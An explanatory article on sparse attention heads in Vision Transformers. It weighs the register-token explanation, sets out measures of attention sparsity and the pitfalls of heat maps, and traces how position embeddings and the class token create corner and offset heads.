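# Sparse attention heads in Vision Transformers and the register-token explanation

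## Vision Transformers, attention heads and register tokens

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2020 by applying the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, directly to images. Its central operation is attention, which lets each patch take in information from the others. The network runs attention in many parallel units called attention heads. People who study how a ViT reaches its output often begin by plotting which patches each head draws on.

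In a sparse attention head, nearly all the attention visible in a plot goes to the same one or few patches for most query patches. This happens even in the first layers. One proposed explanation is that the model lacks spare tokens for its internal work, and that extra tokens, called registers, would take over this attention. Whether this is plausible depends on what an attention weight is and what information a token holds when the head reads it.

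### One image through the model

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes three models, the smallest of which is ViT-B/16. This model cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch flattens into a list of 768 numbers. A learned matrix maps that list to a vector, which also has 768 numbers in this model but 1,024 in the next size up. This vector is called the patch token, and it keeps that name as it changes from layer to layer.

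The model adds a class token, usually written [CLS], in front of the patch tokens, bringing the total to 197. This token starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image and doesn't correspond to any patch. The classifier takes its final state as input.

The model then adds a learned vector, called a position embedding, to each token. Each place in the sequence has its own embedding. Attention by itself ignores order, so without these embeddings, shuffling the patches would only shuffle their outputs in the same way. At the start of training, the embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional grid, so the model has to learn which patches are neighbours.

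Twelve layers follow. Each consists of an attention step and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network that processes every token separately, expanding its vector to 3,072 numbers and bringing it back to 768. Both steps add their output to what is already there:

$$z' = z + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'))$$

Here $z$ stands for the 197 token vectors and MSA for multi-head self-attention, in which the layer's twelve heads run in parallel. The running sum at each token is called the residual stream. LN is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of each token's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. A token vector ten times as long as its neighbours therefore enters the next step at an ordinary size, but keeps its length in the residual stream. After the twelfth layer, the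 model applies a final LayerNorm to the class token, and a classifier turns the result into a score for each class.

Only the attention step moves information between tokens, so when an image enters layer 1, each patch token holds only its own pixels and position. A first-layer head can't pick out a patch because it belongs to a dog unless the patch's own 16 by 16 pixels show that it does.

### What one head computes

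ViT-B/16 has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, 144 in all. Write $h_i$ for the vector of token $i$ after LayerNorm. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors of 64 numbers each, the query $q_i$, the key $k_i$ and the value $v_i$. The head's output at token $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{197} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{197} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64}\right)}$$

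The query comes from the token that receives information, and the key comes from a token that might supply it. Their dot product, divided by 8 to limit its size, is the attention score. The value is the information that token $i$ receives from token $j$ if the weight $A_{ij}$ is large. "Token $i$ attends to token $j$" means only that this weight is large. The model joins the outputs of the twelve heads into one vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by another learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

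The fraction on the right is the softmax. It exponentiates each score, which makes it positive, and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials for that query, so each row of the attention matrix $A$ sums to one. A head must therefore distribute a total weight of 1 across the tokens, even if none of them holds anything useful to token $i$.

Column $j$ holds the attention that token $j$ receives from all 197 queries. Unlike a row, a column has no fixed sum. Its sum can be anything from almost 0 to almost 197, and the average across columns is 1. An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from many queries in a head.

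The exponential also makes it easy for a row to become very sharp. Suppose 196 tokens have the same score for a query and another token scores higher. With a lead of 5, that token gets about 43% of the attention, and with a lead of 8, about 94%. If all the scores were equal, it would get about 0.5%.

### Looking at heads

One of the two usual ways to look at a head is an attention map, which shows one row of the matrix as a heat map over the image. The row holds the weights for a single query, and the 196 weights on patch tokens are arranged in the original 14 × 14 grid. The query is usually the class token in the last layer, because the classifier takes its input from there. The class token has no square on the grid, so the map leaves out any weight on it.

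The other way is to plot the whole matrix, with queries down the side and keys along the top. Attention from each patch to its near neighbours then appears as bands along the diagonal. A token that receives attention from many queries appears as a vertical line, and the blog post *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* uses such lines to locate sinks. The whole matrix is hard to display because, for ViT-B/16, it has 38,809 cells per head per image. In their teaching tool *ViT-Explainer*, Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) cut images into only nine patches so that a 10 × 10 matrix fits on the screen. They caution that attention at this coarse resolution may differ in kind from attention in a standard model.

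These plots support only a loose trend from local attention in early layers to global attention in late ones. Goldfarb's undated forum post *hypothesis on composition circuits in vision transformers* shows matrices for a photograph of a vehicle in which the diagonal bands of the early layers give way to more global patterns from layer 8 or 9. But Dosovitskiy and colleagues computed the average distance across the image over which each head of a larger ViT gathers information, and found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image while others stay consistently local. A first-layer head that attends across the image is therefore not strange in itself. A sparse head is odd because so many queries attend to the same spot.

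By March 2024, researchers had studied individual attention heads extensively in language models but much less in vision models. Sonia Joseph set out to address this gap in a post that month, *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*. The post presented Prisma, a software library for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network. Its preliminary results included an overview of attention heads in a ViT with 49 patches and a class token, which give each head a 50 × 50 attention matrix.

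Joseph found the first-layer heads "extremely geometric" and named three types: a corner head, an edges head and a modulus head. The post does not define the modulus head, but the name presumably refers to a pattern that repeats at a fixed interval along the flattened sequence. Patches in the same column would give such a pattern, since they lie seven places apart in a 7 × 7 grid. The finding interested her because a flattened list of patches contains no explicit corners, edges, rows or columns, so the model must have learned them in training. She identified the types from attention scores, before the softmax. These scores sometimes looked easier to interpret than the final weights, and she listed how to relate the two as an open problem. Her types do not include heads that put nearly all their weight on one or two patches. A corner head may well do this after the softmax, but that would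 need checking.

The post lists registers among its open problems. Joseph suggested taking a model with registers, removing a few to see what breaks, and checking whether some heads specialise in attending to registers.

### Registers and the two versions of the explanation

A register is an extra learned input token that does not correspond to any image patch. It passes through all the layers alongside the patch tokens and the class token, and the model discards the register's output at the end.

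*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) added register tokens to ViTs trained from scratch, following earlier work on memory tokens in language models. The registers are inserted just after the patch embedding. Most of the experiments use four, which raises computation by less than 2%. With four registers, ViT-B/16 would have 201 tokens, and each query would still divide a total attention weight of 1 among them. The practice has spread; for example, *ViT-5* (2026), an updated ViT design, includes four registers by default.

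Darcet and colleagues wanted to get rid of outlier tokens, which are patch tokens whose vectors are about ten times as long as the rest and which emerge around the middle layers of large models. They were not trying to explain sparse heads in early layers. Applying their explanation there is a further step, and it can mean two different things.

The weak version of the register-token explanation is that if the model is trained with registers, the attention that now falls on a few patches will fall on the registers instead. It does not explain why the heads are sparse.

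The strong version of the explanation is that these heads are sparse because the model needs spare tokens for storage or computation and, having none, uses a few patches instead. It comes from the hypothesis of Darcet and colleagues that large, well-trained models use redundant patch tokens to "store, process and retrieve" information about the whole image. Later papers often repeat this hypothesis as if it were part of the definition of registers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), for instance, describes them as "dedicated computational units". *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this, even where registers are known to matter. It found that a single token could reproduce most of the effect of four trained registers in one model's last attention layer, and suggests that registers may mainly hold large activations.

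The weak and strong versions need different evidence. If someone trains a ViT with registers and the early heads still attend to the same few patches, that would refute the weak version. It would also count heavily against the strong one, because those heads would not be using the spare tokens the model supposedly lacked. If the attention does move to the registers, that supports only the weak version. A head with nothing useful to retrieve must still put its attention weight somewhere, and a register can serve for that as well as a patch of sky. Support for the strong version would also require evidence that later steps use information held in the favoured token.

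The storage half of the strong version has a further problem in the first layer. Attention carries information from the token with the key to the token with the query, so when 197 queries all point at one patch, they are reading from it, not writing to it. In layer 1 that patch contains only its own pixels and position, because no earlier layer could have added anything else. Storage becomes possible from layer 2 onwards. For layer 1, a defender of the strong version would have to argue that the heads need some fixed vector to compute with, which is different from arguing that the model is short of memory.

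### Why the answer matters for interpretability

An attention map alone can't show whether a model used the contents of a patch, because it shows only the attention weights, while the head's output is the sum of the patches' value vectors multiplied by those weights. Suppose a ViT correctly classifies a photograph of a bird, and the map for one head shows a single bright patch in an empty corner of the sky. If the patch's value vector is close to zero, the patch adds almost nothing to the output, even with a weight of 0.9. If the value vector is the same for every image, the patch's contents don't affect the decision. In both cases, an analyst who reports that the model relied on the sky is wrong.

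Interventions give better evidence. Joseph describes a head in layer 11 whose class-token row collects information from a cat's ears and face. When she patched the head's output at the class token, replacing it with a stored activation from another run, the model's prediction flipped from tabby cat to Border collie. This flip makes it believable that the model used the bright patches as evidence.

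If registers did take over the attention of sparse heads, the maps would look cleaner but would not necessarily be more trustworthy. *Register and [CLS] tokens induce a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) reports that registers yield cleaner maps in large versions of DINOv2, a family of ViTs trained without labels, but that the last-layer maps do not faithfully show how the model forms its representation of the whole image. Information from the registers dominates that representation, and a heat map over patches leaves it out. The paper recommends building future general-purpose vision models without register tokens, whereas *ViT-5* includes them.

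## How to tell whether a head really attends to only a few patches

A heat map with one bright patch is weak evidence that a head is sparse. The patch may look bright only because the plotting code rescaled the attention weights, and even an accurate map covers only one of the 197 queries on one image. Anyone who can run the model can check whether the head is sparse by examining its full attention matrix on many images.

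### A bright patch with 2% of the attention

Suppose a query gives [CLS] a weight of 0.90 and patch A a weight of 0.02. The other 195 patches share the remaining 0.08 equally, about 0.0004 each. A heat map leaves out the weight on [CLS]. If the plotting code divides the 196 patch weights by the largest one, A appears at full brightness and every other patch at about 2% brightness. The map shows a single bright patch, although A received only 2% of the attention.

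The map does rank the patches correctly, since A has 49 times the weight of any other patch. It is misleading about the amount.

Ordinary display code works this way. In *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, a tutorial for the Keras library, Gosthipaty and Paul (2022) draw one map that combines all layers, dropping the [CLS] column and dividing by the maximum. Their heat maps for single heads also drop the column but leave the scaling to the plotting library, which by default sets the ends of the colour scale to each map's minimum and maximum. In the example, this would put the other 195 patches at the bottom of the scale.

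Dropping [CLS] can distort measurements as well as pictures. The same tutorial computes the average attention distance that Dosovitskiy and colleagues used to compare heads. Its code removes the [CLS] column but does not rescale the remaining weights, so they no longer sum to one. If a head gives [CLS] 0.90 of its attention and spreads the other 0.10 evenly over the image, the code would return an average distance of about 12 pixels, less than the width of one patch. The average distance for evenly spread attention in a 224-pixel image is about 116 pixels, so the head would look extremely local even though it has no spatial preference.

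In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) avoid this by keeping two sets of weights. To measure where in the image a head attends, they rescale each row so that its patch weights sum to one. To measure how much attention passes between [CLS] and the patches, they use the original weights. In the example, patch A has 20% of the rescaled weight, and the 90% on [CLS] is kept as a separate figure.

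An attention map that leaves out [CLS] is most likely to mislead in the early layers. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) recorded which token received the most attention in each layer of three large ViTs. In all three, it was mainly [CLS] in the early layers and patch tokens in the deeper ones.

### Four patterns that look alike on a heat map

Even when the patches do receive most of the attention, a few bright squares can come from four different patterns in the matrix.

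In a stripe head, every query attends to the same token, which produces a vertical stripe in the attention map. The register explanation fits this pattern best, because a register could replace that token.

In a diagonal head, each query attends to itself or to a neighbour at a fixed offset, which gives a band along the diagonal of the attention matrix. A heat map for one query shows one bright patch, as in a stripe head, but the patch's position changes with the query. A register could hardly replace these patches, since the 196 queries have 196 different targets.

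In a content-following head, the target depends on what the image shows. Each query may have its own target, such as another part of the same object, or all queries may share one. A shared target produces a perfect stripe in the attention matrix for a single image, but the stripe moves from one image to the next. Fesser and colleagues built a small example of a shared target by training a two-layer transformer on sequences of 32 random vectors. The model had to add a transformed copy of one vector to every token. That vector was the one that pointed furthest along a fixed direction, so its position changed from sequence to sequence. In the second layer, the strongest column belonged to the correct token in 97.81% of sequences, and that token received 96.68% of the attention on average. Averaging the attention matrices over many sequences would give each position about 1/32 of the attention,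 and the stripe would disappear.

In a partly selective head, a few queries attend sharply and the rest spread their attention widely. A second toy model from Fesser and colleagues has a similar split between tokens that needed no change from the attention step and tokens that did. Queries from the tokens that needed no change put 99.29% of their attention on one dedicated token, while the others put 1.22% there, less than the 3.13% that an even split would have given. Looking at one kind of row in the attention matrix therefore reveals almost nothing about the other kind. The usual map for a ViT shows only the row for the [CLS] query, which is one of 197, and a head isn't sparse if only that row is sharp.

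### What each measure captures

**Entropy and effective number of tokens.** The entropy of a row, and the effective number of tokens derived from it, are

$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}, \qquad n_i = \exp(H_i)$$

A row that divides its attention evenly among $m$ tokens has $n_i = m$, so $n_i$ is 1 for a query that attends to a single token and 197 for one that attends to all tokens equally. The query with 0.90 on [CLS] has an effective number of 2.2, or about two tokens. Dropping [CLS] and rescaling the remaining weights raises this to 112, so the query spreads its attention to patches over more than half of the image.

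Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of patches, which puts it between 0 and 1 and makes it easier to compare models with different grids. With or without this scaling, entropy doesn't show which tokens a query attends to, so a stripe and a diagonal can have the same value. A long tail of small weights also raises entropy substantially. A row with half its attention on one token and the rest spread evenly over 196 others has an effective number of 28, although most people would call that row concentrated.

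**Top-$k$ mass** is the sum of the $k$ largest weights in a row. It is easier to read than entropy, but it depends on the choice of $k$. If a head divides its attention evenly among four patches, the top-1 mass is 0.25 and the top-4 mass is 1. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* found groups of four in DINOv2 and in SigLIP, a model that learns by matching images to captions. Like entropy, top-$k$ mass does not show where the tokens with the largest weights are.

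The **column sum** $c_j = \sum_i A_{ij}$ is the total attention that token $j$ receives. Fesser and colleagues divide it by the number of queries and call the result sink strength. A large column sum rules out a pure diagonal, but it doesn't show how the attention is distributed among the queries. A sum of about 49 could mean that 49 queries attend only to that token, or that all 197 put a quarter of their attention on it.

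**Maximum-to-median ratio.** *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* divides the largest column sum by the median one. It reports ratios of up to 292 for DINOv2, 353 for SigLIP and 110 for CLIP, another image-and-caption model, but only 3.7 for DiT, a transformer that generates images. A large ratio can correspond to a modest share of the attention. With 197 tokens, a token that receives 100 times as much attention as each of the others gets about 34% of the total. The share can be much smaller when [CLS] receives most of the attention, because the median column is then tiny. If every query had the weights from the example, patch A would receive 49 times the median but only 2% of the attention.

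**Thresholds for a sink.** Fesser and colleagues call token $s$ an $\epsilon$-sink for a set of queries $I$ if

$$A_{is} \geq 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i \in I$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, every query in the set must give the token at least 90% of its attention. The choice of queries matters as much as $\epsilon$. In a partly selective head, a token may be a sink for the selective queries but fail the test when the set includes the others.

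Other papers use $\epsilon$ differently. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) counts a head as having a sink if the average attention to the first token exceeds $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon = 0.3$, so here a larger $\epsilon$ is stricter. The paper reports no principled way to find the best threshold, and it fixes the sequence length to keep comparisons fair. For a ViT, that means fixing the image size and patch size. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) requires a token's average attention to exceed the average for all other tokens by at least $\epsilon$. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a cutoff relative to the mean column sum and mentions a value of 1,000 from earlier work.

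These definitions can disagree about the same token. Suppose every query in ViT-B/16 gives some token 0.4 of its attention. The token passes the 0.3 threshold and exceeds the average of the others by about 0.397, but it fails the test of Fesser and colleagues at $\epsilon = 0.1$. Its column sum is 79 times the mean, which is below the cutoff of 1,000, but no token in this model could reach that cutoff because the largest possible column sum is 197 times the mean. A cutoff taken from long texts can therefore rule out sinks in a ViT simply because the ViT has too few tokens.

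The survey also defines a true sink as one that receives high attention and carries little information. Requiring low information would assume part of the answer to what sparse heads are doing, so it is better to define a sink by attention alone and examine value vectors and head outputs separately.

**Dependence on the query.** None of these measures directly tests whether different queries attend to different places. Normalised mutual information (NMI) does. Let $\bar{p}$ be the average of all $N$ patch rows after rescaling. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues compute

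$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H_i}{\sqrt{\ln N \cdot H(\bar{p})}}$$

The numerator measures how much knowing the query patch helps in guessing the attended patch. The value is 0 if all rows are the same and 1 if each query attends to a single patch that no other query attends to.

A head can have an NMI near 0 without being sparse, because its rows can be identical but diffuse. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) found such rows in the later layers of a ViT-B/16 trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a model to give similar outputs for two views of the same image. Queries from two different places produced almost identical maps that traced the shape of the object. NMI was much lower there than in a model that learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images.

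A high NMI can also be misread. As Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues rightly caution, NMI measures query dependence, not locality. If each patch attended only to the patch diametrically opposite it in the image, NMI would be 1, but most of the attention would be between distant patches. *UNIP* (2025) nevertheless interprets a high NMI as more local attention, and *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) uses the unnormalised version to quantify a bias towards locality.

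The table compares the measures on idealised heads with 196 patch tokens and no [CLS]. Each selective query puts 0.90 of its attention on its target patch and spreads the other 0.10 evenly over the remaining patches. In the partly selective head, 49 queries share a target and the other 147 attend to all patches equally.

| Pattern | Effective number of tokens | Share of attention in the strongest column | Maximum-to-median ratio | NMI |
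| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stripe | 2.3 | 90% | 1,755 | 0 |
| Diagonal | 2.3 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.84 |
| Content-following, shared target | 2.3 | 90% | 1,755 | 0 |
| Partly selective | 2.3 for 49 queries, 196 for 147 | 23% | 58 | 0.09 |

Averaging the entropy over all queries in the partly selective head gives an effective number of about 65 patches, which doesn't describe any of the queries, so plotting the distribution over queries is better. The stripe and the content-following head have identical values throughout because no measure on a single image can tell them apart.

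To test whether a head's target is fixed or changes with the image, we can find the strongest column of the attention matrix for each image and count how often it lies at the same position. If the head favours a group of patches, we need to compare the whole group, since the order within it may change. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* found fixed targets near a corner in DINOv2 and SigLIP, but the patches that attracted attention in CLIP's middle layers changed with the image.

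A head's target needs to be found separately in each image. In language models such as LLaMA, the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, so researchers can often assume the target's position. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested the same assumption on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, where the first position was the strongest sink less than 0.1% of the time.

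Consistency can be misleading because photographs tend to share a layout, with sky at the top and the main object in the middle. A head that responds to content, such as plain blue patches, might therefore attend to a top corner repeatedly. Mirroring the images helps distinguish the effect of content from that of position. If the target stays in the left corner after the flip, the head is following position, and if it moves to the right corner with the sky, the head is following content.

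### Scores and weights

Some plots show attention scores and others show attention weights, and the labels are not reliable. Joseph uses "attention scores" for the values before the softmax, while Gosthipaty and Paul use the same term for the values after it. Adding up a row is a quick check, since only weights must sum to one.

A plot of scores can look very different from a plot of attention weights. In the example with patch A, the scores could be 0 for the 195 ordinary patches, 3.9 for A and 7.7 for [CLS]. A would be about half as bright as [CLS] on a plot of scores, but after the softmax it would have only one forty-fifth of the weight of [CLS]. If A were a corner patch and every query had these scores, the score plot would show a clear corner head, even though 90% of the attention would go to [CLS]. Joseph's corner head could be such a case.

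Scores are also comparable only within a row. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, so a query whose whole row is bright isn't attending more strongly than any other. Plots of scores are still useful for finding geometric structure in places where the weights are too small to see after the softmax. They show which tokens a head attends to most, but measuring how much attention each one gets requires the weights.

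### Averages, single images and heads with several behaviours

Many published maps average over the heads of a layer. Suppose one of twelve heads puts 96% of its attention on patch P and the other eleven spread theirs evenly over all tokens. The average gives P about 8.5% and every other token about 0.5%. When the map is scaled to its maximum, P appears at full brightness and everything else is below 6%, so the layer looks sparse even though eleven of its heads are diffuse. Averaging can also hide sparse heads. If each of the twelve heads puts nearly all its attention on a different patch, each of those patches gets about 8% and the layer looks moderately diffuse.

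Neighbouring heads can behave very differently. Fesser and colleagues found that some heads in DINOv2-L, a large version of DINOv2, formed sinks on nearly 80% of inputs while adjacent heads never did. Even the heads that formed sinks had none on roughly one input in five, so a researcher who plotted only one of those inputs would have misclassified the head.

More images of the same kind may not be enough. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for inspecting attention heads in language models across a broad range of text. It examines an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had studied for its role in computing the width of a line of text, where it attends from one line break to the previous one. On general text, the head also links the two pieces into which the model splits a year, so that in 1776 the piece "776" attends to "1", and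 it links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

When Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs, the three behaviours formed separate clusters, which made them fairly confident that a single head was doing several unrelated things. Their description still missed a limit that they had not seen in the attention patterns. When they tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had known another head for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but this seemed to be one instance of a more general behaviour, picking out earlier content that the model is about to repeat.

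This evidence comes from language models, and early ViT heads may not be as versatile. But the same sampling problem applies to ViTs. A head that looks like a stripe head on a hundred photographs of animals may behave differently on documents, night scenes or drawings.

### Assigning a head to a pattern

The following procedure treats each head separately and uses attention weights after the softmax. The thresholds are conventions, so it is worth checking whether the result holds with different ones.

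1. Collect the full attention matrices for several hundred varied images, with every token included. Record the average weight that patch queries give to [CLS]. If it exceeds one half, the head is mainly a stripe head with [CLS] as its target, and a patch map shows only what is left over. To study that remainder, rescale the patch weights and continue, but keep the [CLS] figure next to every later result.
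2. Compute the top-4 mass for each patch query and call the query selective if the value is above 0.5. If almost no queries are selective, the head is diffuse and belongs to none of the four patterns. If only a minority are, it is partly selective. If most are, go on.
3. Find the strongest token for each selective query and compare these targets within an image. If they lie at the same offset from their queries, the head is diagonal. If they differ and have no common offset, it is content-following. If most queries share one target or a small group of targets, go on.
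4. Compare the shared targets across images and their mirrored copies. The head is a stripe head if the position stays fixed, and content-following if the target moves with the image content.
5. Repeat the steps on other kinds of images. If the answer changes, report how often each pattern occurs instead of giving the head a single label.

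## How position and the class token attract early-layer heads

A head can attend to the same target in every image only if it relies on an input that doesn't depend on the image. Layer 1 has two such inputs, the position embeddings and the class token. Either one can make a head sparse, whether or not the model has enough spare tokens.

### The four terms of a first-layer score

When the first layer receives patch $i$, its vector is the sum $x_i = e_i + p_i$. The vector $e_i$ comes from the patch's pixels, and $p_i$ is its position embedding. Let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ be the matrices that produce a head's queries and keys, and let $M = W_Q^\top W_K$. Leaving LayerNorm aside for the moment, the dot product of a query and a key expands into four terms:

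$$q_i \cdot k_j = \underbrace{e_i^\top M e_j}_{\text{content–content}} + \underbrace{e_i^\top M p_j}_{\text{content–position}} + \underbrace{p_i^\top M e_j}_{\text{position–content}} + \underbrace{p_i^\top M p_j}_{\text{position–position}}$$

The content–content term can link patches that look alike, such as two patches of grass. With a large content–position term, dark patches might attend to the top edge, and with a large position–content term, patches in the bottom row might attend to bright patches anywhere. The position–position term doesn't depend on the pixels, so for ViT-B/16 it is a fixed table of 196 × 196 numbers that anyone with the trained weights can compute without running the model.

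If this term dominates, the head attends to the same places in every image. To see whether those places are neighbours or a fixed corner, write each position embedding as the average $\bar p$ of all the embeddings plus a deviation $\tilde p_i$:

$$p_i^\top M p_j = \bar p^\top M p_j + \tilde p_i^\top M p_j$$

The part with $\bar p$ is the same for every query. If it is much larger for the top-left patch than for any other, every query attends to that patch and the attention matrix has a stripe. The part with $\tilde p_i$ changes with the query's position and can produce a diagonal.

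A one-dimensional example shows how the diagonal can arise. Suppose the embedding of column $c$ is the point $(\cos \omega c, \sin \omega c)$ on a circle. If $M$ is the identity matrix, the term for a query in column $c$ and a key in column $d$ is $\cos(\omega(d - c))$. This is largest at $d = c$, so each patch attends to itself. If $M$ rotates the query by the angle $\omega$, the term becomes $\cos(\omega(d - c - 1))$, and each patch attends to its right-hand neighbour. A slow wave has a broad peak covering several nearby patches, and adding faster waves narrows it. A trained model's embeddings are less regular, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that patches close together tend to have similar embeddings, as in the example.

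For a head to be sparse on every image, the position–position term must be large compared with the changes the other three terms can make. Suppose it gives a corner patch an attention score 8 higher than each of the other 196 tokens, after division by $\sqrt{64}$. If the other three terms change this difference by at most 1, the corner gets between 85% and 98% of every query's attention, whatever the image shows. If they can change it by 4, the share can range from 22% to almost 100%, and the head is sparse only on some images.

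Some ViTs have a separate position term. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) describes a common design that adds a learned number $B_{ij}$ to each score, which depends only on the offset between the two patches. Such a term might seem unable to favour a fixed corner, since the corner lies at a different offset from each query. But suppose $B_{ij}$ falls by 3 for every step to the right or down. With rows $r$ and columns $c$,

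$$B_{ij} = -3\,(r_j - r_i) - 3\,(c_j - c_i)$$

Within one row of the attention matrix, $r_i$ and $c_i$ are constants, so they cancel in the softmax. If nothing else affects the scores, every query places about 90% of its attention on the top-left patch. A relative position term can therefore produce corner heads as well as neighbour heads.

### How LayerNorm complicates the split

Two of LayerNorm's steps, subtracting the mean and applying a learned scale, are linear, so they leave the four terms separate. But LayerNorm also divides each vector by its standard deviation $\sigma$, which depends on content and position together. With $e$ and $p$ now standing for the vectors after the subtraction, and $M$ including the learned scale, the score becomes

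$$q_i \cdot k_j = \frac{\text{four terms}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top (e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_j} + \text{terms without } j$$

The constant vector $b$ comes from LayerNorm's learned shift and from any bias in the query projection. The term with $b$ depends only on the key, so it is the same for every query and can produce a stripe by itself. The softmax cancels the terms without $j$.

Dividing by $\sigma_j$ makes the position–position term depend on content as well as position. Suppose the numbers in a corner's position embedding have a variance of 1, and the corner's content adds a variance of perhaps 0.25 if it shows plain sky or 4 if it shows leaves. When content and position are uncorrelated, $\sigma_j$ is 1.12 for the sky and 2.24 for the leaves, so the same position embedding counts half as much in the leafy corner. A lead of 8 would shrink to 4, and the corner's share of the attention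 would fall from 94% to 22%. A researcher who compared the two images might conclude that the head detects sky, although nothing in its score responds to sky as such. Recording $\sigma$ for each token during a run and treating it as a fixed number gives an exact split of the score for that image.

From layer 2 onwards, patch tokens also contain what earlier layers added, so reading content and position off the input no longer works. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates them by averaging. The positional part is the average vector at one position over many images, minus the average over all positions. The content part is what remains of a particular image's vector after subtracting the average at that position.

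The paper applies this method to 5,000 images in a supervised ViT-B/16 and in a version of DINOv2-B with registers. In both models, interactions that involve content account for most of the energy in the query-key scores, particularly in the deeper layers. But heads specialise, and some rely mainly on position–position interactions.

Position could still matter a lot for sparse heads despite these results, because energy is a poor guide to where attention goes. Energy adds up squared contributions over all pairs of patches, before the softmax. Suppose the position term adds 8 to the score of one corner patch and nothing elsewhere, while the content terms vary by about 1 on every patch. For each query, the content terms have about three times the energy of the position term, yet the corner receives about 90% of the attention.

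### Neighbour heads in every model, repeating patterns in some

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2023) compared individual heads across six ViT-B/16 models. One was trained on class labels and one was CLIP. DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, and MoCo were trained contrastively, while MAE and BEiT were trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. For each head, the researchers shifted every patch's attention map to put the query at the centre, then averaged the maps over 5,000 images. If a head always attends to the patch on the query's left, the averaged map has a bright spot just left of the centre.

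Some heads attended almost entirely to their own position, some to a wider neighbourhood, and some along a row or column. Others, called offset heads, attended to a point or region a fixed distance above, below or to one side of the query. All six models had offset heads. In the label-trained, CLIP and contrastive models, these heads were usually in the first three to six layers, but MAE and BEiT also had them in deeper layers.

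Walmer and colleagues believe that ViTs need offset heads, because the architecture has no other easy way to test whether one feature lies directly to the left of another. The argument is plausible, but it rests on finding the heads in every model, and removing them would be a stronger test. Offset heads are diagonal heads, one of the sparse patterns, and a position–position term is enough to produce them.

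An offset head may still use a spare token. If each patch attends to the one on its left, the 14 patches in the left-hand column have no such patch, but their attention weights must still sum to 1. Plotting the attention from those 14 patches separately would show where it goes.

In all six models, the first layers had more far-reaching heads than layers 3 to 6, whereas Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported that attention distance increases with depth. But a long average distance doesn't show that a head gathers information from the whole image. If every patch in ViT-B/16 attended to one corner, the average distance would be about 161 pixels, compared with 116 pixels for evenly spread attention. Some of the far-reaching early heads could therefore be attending to a corner.

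In the label-trained model and CLIP, Walmer and colleagues found what they called sparse repeating patterns: in layers 7 to 12, the same few scattered patches received strong attention across many heads, whether the query was [CLS] or a patch. Writing before Darcet and colleagues proposed registers, they suggested that these layers no longer process the layout of the scene and instead contribute to the final decision. The patterns look like those of the sparse early heads, but they occur in the second half of the network. The favoured patches also change from image to image, which a fixed position–position term can't explain on its own.

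DINO offers a closer parallel, because some heads in its first three layers produced grid-like patterns when Walmer and colleagues averaged the [CLS] token's attention maps over 5,000 images. A pattern that survives that much averaging must depend largely on position. The researchers guessed that these heads sample the image coarsely. However, the maps show only the [CLS] query, so the patch queries in the same heads may behave differently.

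### Swapping the position embeddings of corner and centre

The 2026 blog post *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, which has not been peer reviewed, gives more direct evidence on fixed corners. In DINOv2, the four patches that become sinks form a 2 × 2 block in the top-left corner. Their position embeddings point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.68 for pairs of other patches. They are also 1.42 times as long as those of other patches.

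The post describes an experiment that swapped the position embeddings of corner and centre patches but left the pixels in place. Attention to the corner fell from 80.3 to 1.7, while attention to the centre rose from 1.0 to 79.8. The post gives no unit for these figures, but each token's column sum would be 1.0 if attention were even. The sink moved with the position embedding, so the plain background often found in the corners of photographs does not explain why heads favoured the corner.

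Setting all position embeddings to zero eliminated the sinks. This is weaker evidence than the swap because DINOv2 never processed images without position embeddings during training, so removing them could disrupt much else in the model. The swap uses only position embeddings that the model learned.

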